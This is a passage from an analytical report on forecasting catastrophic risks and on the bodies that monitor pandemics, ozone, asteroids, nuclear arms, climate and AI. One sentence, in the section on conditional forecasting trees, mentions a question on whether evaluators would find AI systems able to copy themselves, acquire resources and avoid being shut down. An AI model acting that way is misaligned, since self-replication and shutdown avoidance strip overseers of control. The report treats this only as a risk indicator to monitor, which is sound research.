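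Participants' short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of the various risks. The institute had hoped that the most accurate short-run forecasters would share a view of the long run, which would have been a reason to trust that view. The result does not prove that forecasting skill is useless for long-run questions, because participants differed too little in accuracy for much of a relationship to show. But it removes the simplest argument for preferring the superforecasters' 9 percent to the experts' 20 percent. It also doesn't support the argument that the experts must be right about catastrophe because they were less wrong about AI test scores. More questions will have answers in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have declared that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across the board, exists. Superforecasters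 gave that a 1 percent chance and experts 9 percent.

### Why rare events defeat scoring

The results of 2030 will still not show who was right about catastrophe. Suppose the true chance of some disaster is 1 percent and a forecaster says 0.1 percent. Understating the danger tenfold worsens the forecaster's expected Brier score by (0.001 − 0.01)², or 0.000081. Saying 40 percent when the true chance is 50 percent worsens it by 0.01, more than 120 times as much. A forecaster who wants to win therefore has good reason to spend time on ordinary questions and hardly think about the disaster.

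Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend a different rule, which scores forecasters by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. Anyone who calls an event impossible scores minus infinity if it happens, and no later success can make up for it. Under this rule, forecasting 0.1 percent when the true probability is 1 percent lowers the score by 0.014 on average, and forecasting 40 percent when it is 50 percent lowers it by 0.020, so the two errors now receive similar penalties.

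However, changing the scoring rule doesn't produce more evidence. If a disaster has a 1 percent chance of happening, it probably won't happen, and someone who said 0.1 percent will then get a better score under either rule than someone who correctly said 1 percent. Even with a hundred separate dangers of this kind, there is a 37 percent chance that none of them happens and the lower forecasts score better. Extinction forecasts are almost impossible to test. If humanity died out, nobody would be left to compare them, and Alexander points out that survival until 2100 would hardly distinguish a forecast of 3 percent from one of 0.4 percent. Someone who had given the two forecasts equal credit would then be only 50.7 percent confident in the lower one.

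### Scoring people against one another

One proposed remedy is reciprocal scoring. Researchers randomly assign skilled forecasters to two teams that can't communicate, and ask each team to predict the other's median forecast. They can then score the teams within days, even on a question about pandemics in 2050. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argue that if each team believes the other is trying to find the truth, the best way to predict its answer is to study the question carefully. In earlier tests on short-run questions, people rewarded in this way were often about as accurate as people rewarded for predicting the actual outcomes.

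The method is vulnerable to what the teams already know about each other. A team that knows its rivals habitually doubt dramatic claims can predict a low number without thinking about pandemics. Something like this may have happened in 2022. The participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk, and the superforecasters were better at it than the experts. But Hadshar notes that the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, a small community that has spent years discussing forecasts together. The two groups predicted the experts' views about equally well.

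The lower estimates of the best predictors deserve little weight. Among the experts who answered the questions about AI, only five people were in the top fifth. They gave AI a 0.24 percent chance of causing extinction by 2100, compared with 3 percent for all the AI experts. Reciprocal scoring also cannot detect an error that everybody shares, and its inventors concede that teams may agree because of a common misconception. The method is better suited to making people think harder about distant questions than to deciding which answer is true.

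### Signs that should come sooner

Another remedy is to find events in the next few years that would change a reasonable person's view of the distant risk. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock want teams to arrange such events in conditional trees. A tree might first ask whether AI will pass a demanding test of software engineering by 2030, then whether economic growth will become extraordinarily fast, and then how likely a catastrophe would be in each case. They judge a question by its evidence ratio, which is roughly

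difference between the average forecasts in the two cases ÷ average disagreement within each case

Suppose forecasters on average put the risk at 14 percent if AI passes the test and 2 percent if it fails, and that their answers typically differ by 4 points in the first case and 2 in the second. The ratio is the 12-point gap between the averages divided by 3, the mean of the two typical differences, which gives 4. If the question were whether a baseball team will win the championship, the average risk would be the same whether or not the team won, and the ratio would be zero.

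The trees are attractive because they show an institution what to monitor. But the 22 people who disagreed about AI spent much of their time looking for such questions, and even the best one would have been expected to close only about one percentage point of an initial gap of roughly 25. One question was whether an independent evaluator would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics said this finding would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1 to 1 percent. But they thought it had only a 1 percent chance of happening by 2030, so on average they expected to learn almost nothing from the question.

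An event that people consider very unlikely is still worth monitoring if it would change their minds about a risk. People who disagree about the risk could agree in advance on what each side would support if the event happened, such as a pause or a stricter inspection. That agreement would be more useful to a regulator than a shared probability.

### Prediction markets

A market can combine judgements without anyone choosing the forecasters or the weights. In a prediction market, people trade a contract that pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If the contract costs 30 cents, the price implies that the event is about 30 percent likely. Anyone who thinks the true chance is 40 percent can buy at 30 cents and expect to gain 10 cents, and these purchases raise the price. According to Yang and Sandberg, even an attempt to manipulate the price can in theory make it more accurate,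 because informed traders can profit by trading against the manipulator. They also cite an experiment in which a market predicted rates of epidemic disease more accurately than extrapolation from past rates did.

Yang and Sandberg list gambling laws, a shortage of traders and people's impatience as the main limits. Legal exchanges have grown in the United States since they wrote, which may ease the first two, but impatience is harder to overcome. Suppose a contract on a catastrophe within fifty years trades at 5 cents when the true chance is 1 percent. A trader who noticed could pay 95 cents for the opposite contract and expect 99 cents back in fifty years, a total gain of about 4 percent. The same 95 cents in an account that pays 4 percent a year would grow to about $6.75. Traders therefore have no financial reason to correct the price, and it could stay wrong for decades. People who bet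 on the catastrophe may be dead if they win, or the money may be worthless.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock prefer polls that score and combine individual forecasts. They cite evidence that such polls tend to beat markets on questions that last months or years, and polls also make it easier to identify skilled forecasters. Metaculus, a website where people forecast for points and reputation, works in a similar way. Yang and Sandberg report that it did well against both experts and the public during Covid-19.

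The method can't correct for who chooses to take part. In the summer of 2022, Metaculus users put the chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 at 30 percent on a question much like the tournament's, more than three times the superforecasters' figure. Alexander suspects that the site attracts people who already worry about such risks. After reading the tournament's results, he lowered his own estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI from 33 percent to 20 or 25 percent, a bigger change than most participants made.

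### Panels that answer again

The tournament's forecasts stopped on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The following May, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a few participants whether they wanted to revise their forecasts, and most didn't. But a single survey is a poor way to keep paying attention to a risk, and Karger compares it with how governments follow the economy. Since the 1960s, the Survey of Professional Forecasters has regularly asked American forecasters about inflation, growth and unemployment, whether or not these subjects are in the news. He hopes the institute's research will track beliefs about catastrophic risks, and about which policies might work, in the same way. In November 2025 the institute introduced the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which repeats its questions to a group of experts.

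Forecasts from a repeated panel can be tested without waiting for the disaster. The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin showed that if people react sensibly to news, the squared changes in their forecasts add up, on average over many questions, to the fall in p(1 − p), a measure of uncertainty in which p is the forecast probability. A panel that starts at 10 percent has p(1 − p) of 0.09. If it rises to 30 percent after an alarming story and then returns to 10, each move adds 0.04 to the sum of squared changes, yet the panel ends as uncertain as it began. One such episode could be bad luck. If the same thing happened on many questions, it would show that the panel was following the headlines, as the World Economic Forum's respondents seemed to do when infectious diseases jumped from tenth place to first.

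Panels sustain attention fairly well because they consult their members on a fixed timetable and don't depend on a shock to prompt them. Keeping members for thirty years would be harder, since one tournament lost half its experts in a few months. Replacing those who leave makes it difficult to tell whether a change in the results comes from changed opinions or changed membership. A panel also needs staff, payments and an owner, which the Survey of Professional Forecasters has had because central banks and businesses use its results.

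### AI forecasters in 2026

Software could remove some of the burden. The strongest AI forecasters are agents, which use language models to search the web, read what they find and give a probability. Their accuracy has improved steadily since 2022. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of eleven analyses, estimates that the underlying models improve by about 0.9 points a month on its scale. Good surrounding software, such as tools for searching and for combining answers, adds about as much as nine months of model improvement. In a tournament in the autumn of 2025, 86 percent of the winners combined several forecasts, as human tournaments do.

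It is unclear how close AI systems are to the best human forecasters. Speakers in Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting* saw a real possibility that AI would soon outperform superforecasters. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* argues that a leading test, ForecastBench, leaves out much of what skilled forecasters do. The test uses only yes-or-no questions and doesn't measure teamwork, the updating of forecasts or the choice of what to ask. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but the omissions are real and matter for catastrophic risks, where choosing the question is a large part of the work.

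For long-horizon risks, the advantage of an AI forecaster is that it can estimate thousands of indicators every day, including the dull ones, without dropping out after four months. But its forecasts, like those of people, can be checked against few outcomes. Developers often recalibrate a system's forecasts by fitting a curve to its past results, so that events given an 80 percent chance happen about 80 percent of the time, but nobody can fit such a curve for nuclear war. Many copies of one model would also share their mistakes, so averaging their forecasts would help much less than averaging those of independent people. The most promising use is probably to have AI forecast the short-run questions in a conditional tree while people decide what the answers imply.

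### Whether governments act on forecasts

Governments rely on some forecasts. Hurricane warnings save lives, and Karger helps to produce an estimate of retail sales that the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago uses in its discussions of the economy. In these cases officials can see how a model turns data into a number. Karger finds less evidence that forecasts from online crowds, or from experts giving their personal judgement, have yet been useful. It is much harder for an official to defend a decision by citing a probability from a group of strangers than by pointing to analysts who explain what is driving events.

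The 2022 tournament tried to address this by rewarding explanations as well as numerical forecasts. Participants wrote long arguments on both sides, which failed to persuade one another but might help an official understand the dispute. The official would still have to choose between two groups with similar records and very different estimates.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock call the effect on policy the "ultimate elusive metric" because it depends on which options politicians consider possible and how much a change in the odds would alter their view of them. Their estimate of the benefits is openly guesswork. They imagine a 10 percent risk that a biological threat will wipe out humanity, which ordinary expert advice reduces to 8 percent and advice from their tournaments reduces to 5.7 percent. The calculation assumes that the policymaker adopts the better policy, and this step most needs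 evidence. They also propose an experiment that could provide some. Policymakers chosen at random would see forecasts from well-designed or badly designed trees, and researchers would compare how far each group changed its views. The test would be better if it also measured decisions.

Forecasts may not have to look very far ahead to be useful. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock cite models in which policymakers can replace long-run forecasts with short-run ones without losing too much, provided they can adjust their decisions as new information arrives. The three researchers expect the most useful horizon to be between 5 and 40 years, depending on how quickly accuracy decays, because early forecasts are often inaccurate and late ones are worthless even if accurate. They drew the curves behind this estimate from assumptions. The resolved questions of 2022 cover less than three years, over which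 a simple trend line did as well as the forecasters.

Even a successful forecast may leave little evidence that it worked. Speaking at Harvard, Kayyem said that officials should judge themselves by "the harm avoided", and that they spend most of their time on dangers that are both likely and serious. If a warning about an unlikely danger led a government to prevent it, the forecast would look wrong afterwards. To detect the forecast's effect, researchers would have to check whether budgets and decisions changed soon after officials saw it and stayed the same where officials had not seen it.

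## Case histories of bodies that watch a single risk

Forecasts are most useful to governments that already have someone responsible for the risk. Several catastrophic risks have bodies that watch little else, and some have done so for decades. The histories of these bodies record what governments did as well as what people said in surveys. For each body, we can ask what first drew attention to the risk, what renews that attention, what happened when news coverage declined, and whether action followed.

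### Money for pandemics before and after Covid-19

In 1952 the World Health Organization (WHO) set up a network of laboratories around the world to track influenza, which can cause pandemics, and the network has operated without a break since. The laboratories share virus samples, and WHO's experts meet twice a year to recommend which strains the next vaccines should contain. Influenza returns every year and manufacturers need the recommendation, so the network has a reason to continue even when people forget the last pandemic.

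Money for other pandemic threats has risen and fallen with outbreaks. A 2017 World Bank report, quoted in Think Global Health's *Avoiding health spending panic and neglect*, described the world's approach as "one of panic and neglect". *Global investments in pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Micah, Bhangdia and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that yearly spending on preparing for and responding to epidemics rose from $0.18 billion in 2013 to $1.01 billion in 2015, after Ebola had spread through West Africa, then fell to $0.48 billion in 2017. Part of the 2015 money probably paid for fighting Ebola itself, so spending on preparation may have risen and fallen less than these figures suggest.

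Covid-19 brought far more money, but little of it went to preparing for the next pandemic. Micah and colleagues estimate that in 2020 and 2021 donors gave $37.8 billion for the health response to Covid-19 and $1.8 billion for preparedness in poorer countries. The ratio is 21 to 1, compared with about 16 to 1 between relief and preparedness in Healy and Malhotra's records of American disaster spending. *Pandemic preparedness and response* (2024), from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, puts the 2020 peak in preparedness aid at over $1 billion, less than 1 percent of all development assistance that year. Treating the sick had to come first, but the danger of pandemics was obvious in 2020, so forgetting can't be the only reason that preparation gets so little.

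In 2021 a G20 panel proposed $15 billion a year in extra international funding for preparedness, including $10 billion a year for a new fund. Micah and colleagues calculate that preparedness funding in 2020 and 2021 came to 12 percent of the target, but they compare two years of spending with one year's target, so the true share was about 6 percent.

The World Bank has hosted the Pandemic Fund since 2022. According to The Independent Panel's *Financing pandemic prevention, preparedness and response* (2025), the fund had raised about $2 billion by the end of 2024, $700 million of it from the United States, and had awarded $855 million to 47 projects. Pledges for the next two years came to $1 billion, half its goal, and two-thirds of that was from the United States, which had since largely withdrawn from cooperation on global health. Without the American pledge, the fund would have about $170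 million a year. The G20 High Level Independent Panel, which had proposed the fund, concluded in *Closing the Deal* (2025) that the world had become "distracted" from preparing for the next pandemic.

Health aid in general has also shrunk. Devpolicy's *New and important research findings about global health financing* (2025) reports IHME's estimate of $39.1 billion for 2025, less than half the 2021 peak, and a forecast of $36.2 billion for 2030. The OECD's *The latest 2026 ODA projections reveal aid for health is further at risk* (2026), which measures aid differently, projects a fall of 29 to 46 percent between 2024 and 2026. Health aid often pays for the clinics and laboratories that would detect a new disease, though most of it isn't meant for pandemics. In low-income countries, outside sources funded 78 percent of preparedness spending in 2022, according to the G20 panel.

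Many governments cut foreign aid across the board while spending more on defence, and poorer governments have had to spend more on their debts, so the cuts don't show that governments have lost interest in pandemics in particular. The G20 panel sees an opportunity in the growing defence budgets, which could pay for disease surveillance.

Estimates of how much money the world needs are also uncertain. REPPARE's *Closing the Deal* (2026), from a research project at the University of Leeds, reports that in 2021 the G20 panel said at least $34 billion a year in extra public money was needed and promised a return of 300 to one. But in 2025 the panel put average losses from future pandemics at over $700 billion a year, so spending $34 billion a year to prevent all of them would return about 20 to one. The panel adds that losses may be several times higher, but that still wouldn't bring the return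 near 300 to one. Even a return of 5 to one would justify the money, so the inflated figure hurts the panel's credibility more than its case for spending.

### An agreement without its annex

Governments have also tried to make preparedness a legal duty. In 2024 they amended the International Health Regulations, the existing rules on reporting outbreaks, and the changes took effect in September 2025. On 20 May 2025 the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of WHO's member states, adopted the Pandemic Agreement. WHO describes it as legally binding, but it doesn't bind anyone yet, because no country can sign it until governments finish an annex they couldn't agree on.

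The annex would create a system for pathogen access and benefit-sharing. A country that found a dangerous new virus would quickly share samples and genetic data with laboratories abroad, and companies that used them would share the resulting vaccines, tests and medicines. The agreement's target is for participating manufacturers to make 20 percent of their output available to WHO during a pandemic, at least half of it as a donation.

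The dispute is about what companies must promise before they get access. According to the Hindustan Times' *WHO’s pandemic pact paralysed over pathogen sharing* (2026), richer countries want rapid sharing, in some proposals with anonymous users, and have resisted making every user sign an enforceable contract. Developing countries reply that without contracts they would hand over their data with no guarantee of getting vaccines. They also want a share of vaccines in emergencies that fall short of a pandemic, licences for other factories to make the products, and payments linked to companies' revenue.

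Both positions have some basis. European governments argue that compulsory sharing could discourage research, according to The Straits Times' *WHO states strike deal to extend talks on pandemic treaty* (2026). A company that expects to give away part of its output has less reason to invest, and it may be able to get the genetic sequence elsewhere. Cullinan's *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (2026) reports that Pakistan's delegate answered that finding a sequence "somewhere" is different from having lawful and traceable access. Poorer countries can also point out that mpox vaccines took 24 to 27 months to reach them, longer than the 17 months for Covid-19 vaccines, according to Business Standard's *World is more vulnerable to pandemics despite Covid-19 lessons, warns WHO*.

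African countries have proposed what they call a federated model, in which samples and data would stay with the country or region that collected them. A manufacturer would sign one agreement there to see the data and another with WHO to share the benefits. Countries that supply samples would have more control, but laboratories might have to deal with several data holders in the first days of an outbreak.

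The working group on the Pandemic Agreement's PABS annex began meeting in July 2025 and was due to finish by the May 2026 assembly. On 19 May 2026 the assembly extended its deadline by up to a year. The group met again in July, September and November, and on 13 November governments restated the target of May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

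If they meet it, 60 countries must still ratify the agreement before it takes effect. Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand who co-chairs The Independent Panel, told the news agency AFP in May 2026 that entry into force could be two to three years away. WHO's earlier treaty on tobacco, which needed 40 ratifications, took 21 months from adoption to entry into force. At that pace, if the annex is adopted in May 2027, the Pandemic Agreement would take effect in early 2029, about nine years after Covid-19 appeared.

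### Lost attention or conflict over benefits

Attention to pandemics has faded. ETV Bharat's *UN Tries To Build Momentum On Pandemic Preparedness* (2026) reports that wars, natural disasters and AI had displaced them as the main topics when world leaders met at the United Nations in September 2026. The General Assembly still held a special meeting on pandemics, its second since 2023, and its president said that Covid-19 sometimes "feels like a fever dream". Countries failed to agree on a declaration that day but adopted it in October by 153 votes to 3, according to allAfrica's *General Assembly Adopts Pandemic Declaration, but Not By Consensus* (2026). The United States voted against it, objecting partly to its references to the annex. In *We Applaud the Adoption of The Political Declaration* (2026), the campaign coalition Friends of the High-Level Meeting on PPPR welcomes a planned review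 in about two years but finds few measurable or time-bound commitments.

But fading attention is a poor explanation for the delay to the annex. If governments had lost interest, they would probably have skipped meetings, sent junior officials or let the working group lapse. Instead, the group held nine rounds of talks in sixteen months. In November, France's ambassador for global health, who had co-chaired the last stage of negotiations on the agreement itself, returned to help lead the group.

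*WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), written for Third World Network, an advocacy group that sides with developing countries, describes delegates' disagreements in the September round. Most rich countries wanted the pathogens to be shared defined as "including" those on a list, while many developing countries wanted "comprised of", which would limit what they had to hand over. Some rich countries wanted access to pathogens that could cause an international emergency short of a pandemic, but would not promise vaccines during such an emergency. A few delegations said there was no reason to rush, because so much was at stake.

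The conflict is older than Covid-19. Mondaq's *The Pathogen Access And Benefit Sharing (PABS) Impasse* (2026) traces it to a long history of poorer countries sending out samples and later being unable to afford the products made from them. In 2007 Indonesia was withholding samples of H5N1 bird flu from WHO after an Australian company used an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine. Governments did not agree on a framework until 2011. Under it, manufacturers sign contracts promising vaccines or other help in return for samples, but it covers only influenza viruses that could cause a pandemic.

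A new outbreak hasn't ended the deadlock either. In September 2026 the General Assembly's president noted that the fastest-growing Ebola outbreak in history was spreading in Congo, but the November round ended without an annex. Even at its height, attention to Covid-19 didn't persuade rich countries to share vaccines. The United Nations' *Adopting Landmark Declaration, General Assembly Calls for Strengthening High-level International Coordination* reports that by December 2022, 75 percent of people in high-income countries were fully vaccinated against Covid-19, compared with 22 percent in low-income countries.

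Conflict over benefits therefore explains most of the delay to the annex, while lost attention explains more of the funding shortfall. But lost attention can also prolong the conflict. Specialists can negotiate for years while other people work on other issues, but a large concession usually needs a minister or a head of government, who handles issues one at a time. A leader who blocked a deal in 2021 risked being blamed for the next wave, and that risk is smaller now. This may be what Clark meant when she said of the talks, "The longer it drags on, the harder it gets."

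Pandemic preparedness may also lose one of its regular reviewers, the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board (GPMB), which WHO and the World Bank set up in 2018. The Nigerian newspaper *Leadership* reports that the board's mandate is due to end in 2026. GPMB's *A World on the Edge* (2026) calls for independent monitoring of pandemic risk and "sustained political attention".

### Ozone

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe springtime loss of ozone over Antarctica, soon called the ozone hole. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years later.

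The Montreal Protocol requires its parties to reassess their controls at least every four years, using reports from panels of experts on the atmosphere, environmental effects, technology and economics. The parties can then tighten the limits on any chemical already covered without negotiating a new treaty. If they can't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority is enough, provided it includes most of the developed countries voting and most of the developing countries voting. The change binds all parties. The original protocol would only have halved developed countries' use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 the parties agreed to end it by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline forward to 1996.

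This procedure avoids the long wait for ratifications that the Pandemic Agreement still faces. Adding a new chemical is harder, because each country has to ratify the amendment. Since 1991, richer countries have also financed a fund that covers the extra cost of switching to other chemicals in developing countries, and they replenish it every three years.

Ozone had mostly dropped out of the news by the late 1990s, but the parties to the Montreal Protocol kept meeting every year and scientists kept monitoring the atmosphere. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, had been rising since about 2012, although no country was reporting new production. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities tightened enforcement, and by 2019 emissions had fallen sharply. This is strong evidence of lasting attention, because the monitoring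 led a government to act against illegal producers thirty years after the treaty was signed.

Countries have phased out about 99 percent of the chemicals the Montreal Protocol was written to remove. Scientists expect ozone over Antarctica to return to its 1980 level around 2066, so the parties will have to keep watch for about 80 years in all. That is far longer than the one generation that Czech villages stayed uphill after a flood.

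Ozone was an easier problem than most. A small number of companies made CFCs, and they found substitutes. Rich countries also had a selfish reason to act, because ozone loss would cause skin cancer among their own citizens. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed out, which reduced the benefit of free-riding. Regular assessments helped governments tighten the controls, but the assessments might have achieved much less if the substitutes had been expensive.

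### Asteroids

In 1994 astronomers watched the fragments of a comet strike Jupiter. Four years later NASA, prompted by Congress, set out to find 90 percent of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre wide within ten years. It reached the goal slightly late. In 2005 Congress ordered NASA to find 90 percent of the near-Earth asteroids at least 140 metres wide by 2020.

NASA told Congress in 2007 that it couldn't afford a new programme to find and track asteroids. Its budget for this work was only about $4 million in 2009 but had grown to about $40 million by 2014. The increase began before February 2013, when an asteroid some 20 metres wide exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured about 1,500 people, so the explosion can't be the only cause. By 2025 astronomers had found fewer than half of the estimated 25,000 near-Earth asteroids of at least 140 metres. NASA is building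 a space telescope for the search and plans to launch it in 2027 at the earliest.

Congress's order kept the search on the agenda but didn't fund it. Still, astronomers can cite the unfinished legal target every year when they ask for money, while supporters of pandemic preparedness have no comparable one to cite.

After Chelyabinsk, the United Nations endorsed an International Asteroid Warning Network, which links observatories, and a group of space agencies that plans missions to deflect an asteroid. The network issues a warning when an object more than about 10 metres wide has more than a 1 percent chance of hitting the Earth. The agencies consider missions if the object is also more than 50 metres wide and could arrive within 50 years. Because the two bodies agreed on these thresholds beforehand, nobody has to decide during a scare whether it deserves a leader's time.

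The thresholds had their first real test with asteroid 2024 YR4. Astronomers discovered it with a telescope in Chile on 27 December 2024 and estimated that it was 40 to 90 metres wide and might hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. The estimated chance of impact passed 1 percent in late January 2025, and the network issued its warning. By 18 February the estimate had reached 3.1 percent, the highest ever for an object of that size, but less than a week later it was close to zero.

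The estimated chance of impact can rise and fall like this without anyone making a mistake. Suppose observations narrow the asteroid's possible positions on that date to a line 1,270,000 kilometres long, with every position equally likely. If the Earth, which is about 12,700 kilometres wide, lies on the line, the chance of a hit is 1 percent. More observations might shorten the line to 410,000 kilometres. If the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3.1 percent. Once the line has shortened so much that the Earth is no longer on it, the chance falls to zero. Most asteroids that will miss can produce this pattern, so people who see only the headlines may come to think of warnings as false alarms.

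The warning system worked quickly, and people paid attention when they needed to. NASA has also gone beyond watching: in 2022 it deliberately crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and shortened the asteroid's orbit around a larger one by about half an hour.

Mineur, Möller-Loswick and Olin-Pape (2026) point out in *A system under stress* that climate tipping points, such as a collapse of the Atlantic Ocean's main system of currents, have no mechanism like the 1 percent threshold for asteroids. They regard the risk of such a collapse as far higher than that of an asteroid impact. But astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path from a few known forces and check it within weeks. Climate scientists disagree about how close the Atlantic currents are to collapse, so governments would have to agree on whose estimate to use before a threshold could trigger anything.

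### Nuclear arms

After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American and Soviet leaders became more concerned about the spread of nuclear weapons. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, commits five nuclear powers to negotiate towards disarmament and its other members not to acquire nuclear weapons.

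Review conferences every five years renew attention to the treaty, as do inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries without nuclear weapons are not diverting nuclear material to make them. The inspections usually attract little notice. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than Kennedy feared. The treaty may be one reason, along with American promises to defend allies and the cost of a weapons programme.

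The review conferences have a weaker record. Governments agreed on practical steps towards disarmament in 2000 and on an action plan in 2010. They failed to agree on a final document in 2005, 2015, 2022 and 2026. In 2015 they disagreed over plans for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. In 2022 Russia blocked a text that referred to the Ukrainian nuclear power plant its troops had occupied. Nearly every government discusses the subject at these conferences every five years, but any one government can block agreement.

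The large cuts in nuclear warheads came mainly from negotiations between Washington and Moscow. The world's arsenals have shrunk by more than four-fifths since their peak in the mid-1980s, mostly because of agreements and unilateral decisions around the end of the Cold War. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, took effect in 2011. It capped each side's deployed strategic warheads at 1,550 and allowed up to 18 inspections a year.

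Covid-19 halted inspections under New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, in March 2020, and they never resumed. In this case, one catastrophic risk interfered with protection against another. The two countries' presidents extended the treaty for five years in 2021, the only extension its terms allowed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during its war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

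New START ended because its parties had become hostile and had no agreed successor, not because officials forgot the expiry date, which both sides had known for five years. The treaty would lapse unless both governments acted, whereas the Montreal Protocol has no expiry date and binds each government until it chooses to leave. A permanent treaty might therefore survive a period of bad relations better, but the United States and Russia have also withdrawn from permanent arms treaties.

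### Climate change and AI

Governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in 1988. Its volunteer scientists review the published research in cycles of about five to eight years, and governments approve the summaries line by line. The approval process is slow, but it makes the findings hard for a government to reject later. Countries also hold a climate conference almost every year, and under the Paris Agreement of 2015 they submit new national plans every five years.

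These arrangements have kept climate change on the agenda through a recession and a pandemic. Action has been slower, and yearly carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by more than 60 percent since 1990. Governments spent much of 2024 and 2025 disputing whether the main reports of the panel's seventh cycle should be ready for a 2028 review of national climate plans. In January 2026 the United States announced that it would leave both the panel and the UN climate convention. In late 2026 the panel was in its seventh cycle, with a special report on cities due in 2027.

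The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, using the climate panel as a model. It appointed the 40 members in February 2026 over American objections. They serve for three years as individuals and must report every year, to inform a new series of UN meetings on AI that was due to open in Geneva in July 2026. Governments don't approve the text line by line, so the panel can work faster than the climate panel, but governments may find its conclusions easier to ignore.

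The new panel overlaps with the International AI Safety Report, which the British government commissioned after a summit in 2023. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads the report, and its second full edition appeared in February 2026. Both review evidence and have no power to make rules. Both are too new to show whether they can keep governments interested for decades.

### The cases compared

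| Risk | What started attention | What renews it | After the headlines | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemics | Ebola and Covid-19 | Yearly assemblies, occasional UN meetings, voluntary funding | Talks continued, money fell | New reporting rules, but main agreement not in force |
| Ozone | Warning in 1974, ozone hole in 1985 | Four-yearly assessments, three-yearly funding | Parties tightened the rules | Nearly all the original chemicals phased out |
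| Asteroids | Comet impact on Jupiter in 1994 | Legal target, yearly budget | Search continued and grew | Largest objects found, 2020 target missed |
| Nuclear arms | Cuban missile crisis, fear of spread | Five-yearly reviews, inspections | Reviews continued, New START expired | Large cuts until recently, arsenals now modernising |
| Climate change | Scientific warnings in the 1980s | Assessments, yearly conferences, five-yearly plans | Stayed on the agenda | Some, but emissions still rising |
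| AI | Rapid progress since 2022 | Yearly reports | Too early to tell | Too early to tell |

Scheduled reviews have helped keep these risks on the agenda but have not reliably led to action. Ozone, nuclear arms and climate change all have them, with very different results. The bodies that watch influenza, ozone and asteroids have done best after news coverage declined. Each has a technical job that specialists repeat on a schedule, and none requires a government to give up something it considers vital. Either feature could explain their success.

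### Why these histories cannot prove cause

Six cases are too few to separate the possible explanations. The ozone treaty differs from the Pandemic Agreement in its adjustable limits, its scheduled assessments, its fund, its cheap substitutes, the small number of companies involved and the direct threat to rich countries. Any of these could explain why the ozone treaty worked quickly and the Pandemic Agreement has stalled, and comparing the two can't show which.

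Historians also choose their cases knowing how they ended. People study the Montreal Protocol because it succeeded, and may then credit its success to whatever features stand out. A fair test would start with every body that governments created to watch a danger, including those that closed. For example, the American government's PREDICT programme looked for dangerous animal viruses for ten years, and its main funding ended in 2019, shortly before Covid-19. Counting only the surviving bodies makes attention seem to last longer than it does.

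The risks also differ in how much countries must sacrifice to reduce them, and in which countries must make the sacrifice. Searching for asteroids costs a rich country very little. Ending the use of fossil fuels means replacing much of the world's energy supply, and some countries would lose their main source of income. A nuclear power that disarms gives up weapons that its leaders believe protect them. If governments accept strict rules only where the rules require little sacrifice, strict rules will be correlated with success even if they don't cause it.

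Comparisons within one treaty avoid some of these problems. Under the Montreal Protocol, the same parties and panels dealt with both CFCs and methyl bromide, a pesticide that also destroys ozone. Developed countries stopped using CFCs almost entirely in 1996, when most users had substitutes. They were supposed to stop using methyl bromide in 2005, but strawberry and tomato farmers argued that the alternatives were worse or too expensive. The parties let the United States use more than a third of its 1991 amount that year, and smaller exemptions continued for about a decade. Since the institutions were the same, the difference in cost probably explains much of the difference in speed. The yearly review of exemptions may have helped shrink them, but better alternatives were also arriving, and we can't separate the two effects using the records of one pesticide.

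## Institutions meant to cover many risks or the far future

A body that watches only one risk can't tell a government whether to spend its next million pounds on protection against asteroids or pandemics. It may also overlook how one danger weakens protection against another, as when Covid-19 stopped nuclear inspections. Governments and the United Nations have therefore tried listing many risks together, and a few countries have appointed officials to speak for people not yet born.

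### How a national risk register scores danger

Britain has published a National Risk Register since 2008, based on a secret assessment. Recent editions cover nearly 90 risks, from floods to attacks on the electricity grid. For each one, officials write a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst version they consider plausible after discarding highly unlikely ones. They score the scenario from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact, then place it on a grid. The impact score takes account of deaths, injuries, economic costs and other harm.

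| Score | Likelihood | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | 1 to 8 |
| 2 | 0.2% to 1% | 9 to 40 |
| 3 | 1% to 5% | 41 to 200 |
| 4 | 5% to 25% | 201 to 1,000 |
| 5 | Over 25% | More than 1,000 |

The likelihood covers the next five years for accidents and natural hazards, and the next two for deliberate attacks.

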